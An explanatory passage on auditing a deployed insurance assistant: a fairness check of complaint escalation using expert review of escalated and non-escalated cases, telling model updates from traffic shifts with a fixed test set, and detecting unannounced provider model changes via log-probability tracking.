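To check fairness, experts need to review both the complaints the assistant escalated and those it didn't, without seeing its recommendation. Suppose it escalates 250 of 1,000 complaints from women. Experts review 100 of the escalated complaints and find 80 serious, then review 100 of the others and find 8 serious. That implies 200 serious complaints escalated and 60 missed, a true positive rate of 77%. Reviewing only escalated complaints would not reveal the 60 that were missed. The team can repeat this for men, and make new counterfactual pairs from recent complaints.

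Usage figures are a poor substitute for audits. LinkedIn's *SAGE* (2026) describes an incident in which the rate of poor matches in search results rose by 40% in a week, while the closest engagement measure barely moved.

### Telling a model update from a change in traffic

Live accuracy can fall because the provider changed the model or because policyholders started asking different questions. Suppose the assistant gets 60% of flood questions right and 83% of the others. If a storm raises flood questions from 2% to 20% of traffic, overall accuracy will fall from 82.5% to 78.4% even though the assistant hasn't changed.

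To separate the causes, the team can regularly rerun a fixed test set with the same prompt, settings and saved passages:

| Fixed test set | Audited live accuracy | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falls | Different questions, or a change in the live document store |
| Falls | Falls | A model update, possibly with a change in traffic too |
| Falls | Steady | A model update that affects questions few people now ask, or that easier traffic hides |

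A score is "steady" if it varies no more than it would in an A/A test, which is about 1.4 points for the insurer's 1,000 questions. If a model judge does the scoring, the team should also rescore some old replies to check that the judge hasn't changed. The fixed set has to stay separate from the held-out set.

Some providers seem to make unannounced updates. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and tested whether the probabilities of the possible tokens had shifted. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers and none in OpenAI's 19 services. Two providers declined to give details, so the number of real changes is uncertain.

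This check would cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices, so the insurer could run it hourly and rerun the fixed test set whenever it flagged a change. It works only with services that return token probabilities. Of the services that responded on the gateway OpenRouter, 23% did so. The check also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether the answers got worse.

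When the insurer itself chooses to change models, it should run the full set of offline tests first, as Nubank does. Nubank found that GPT-5 didn't look up customer data before replying unless the prompt explicitly instructed it to, while GPT-4.1 had done so without the instruction. Nubank fixed the problem by adding one instruction to the prompt.
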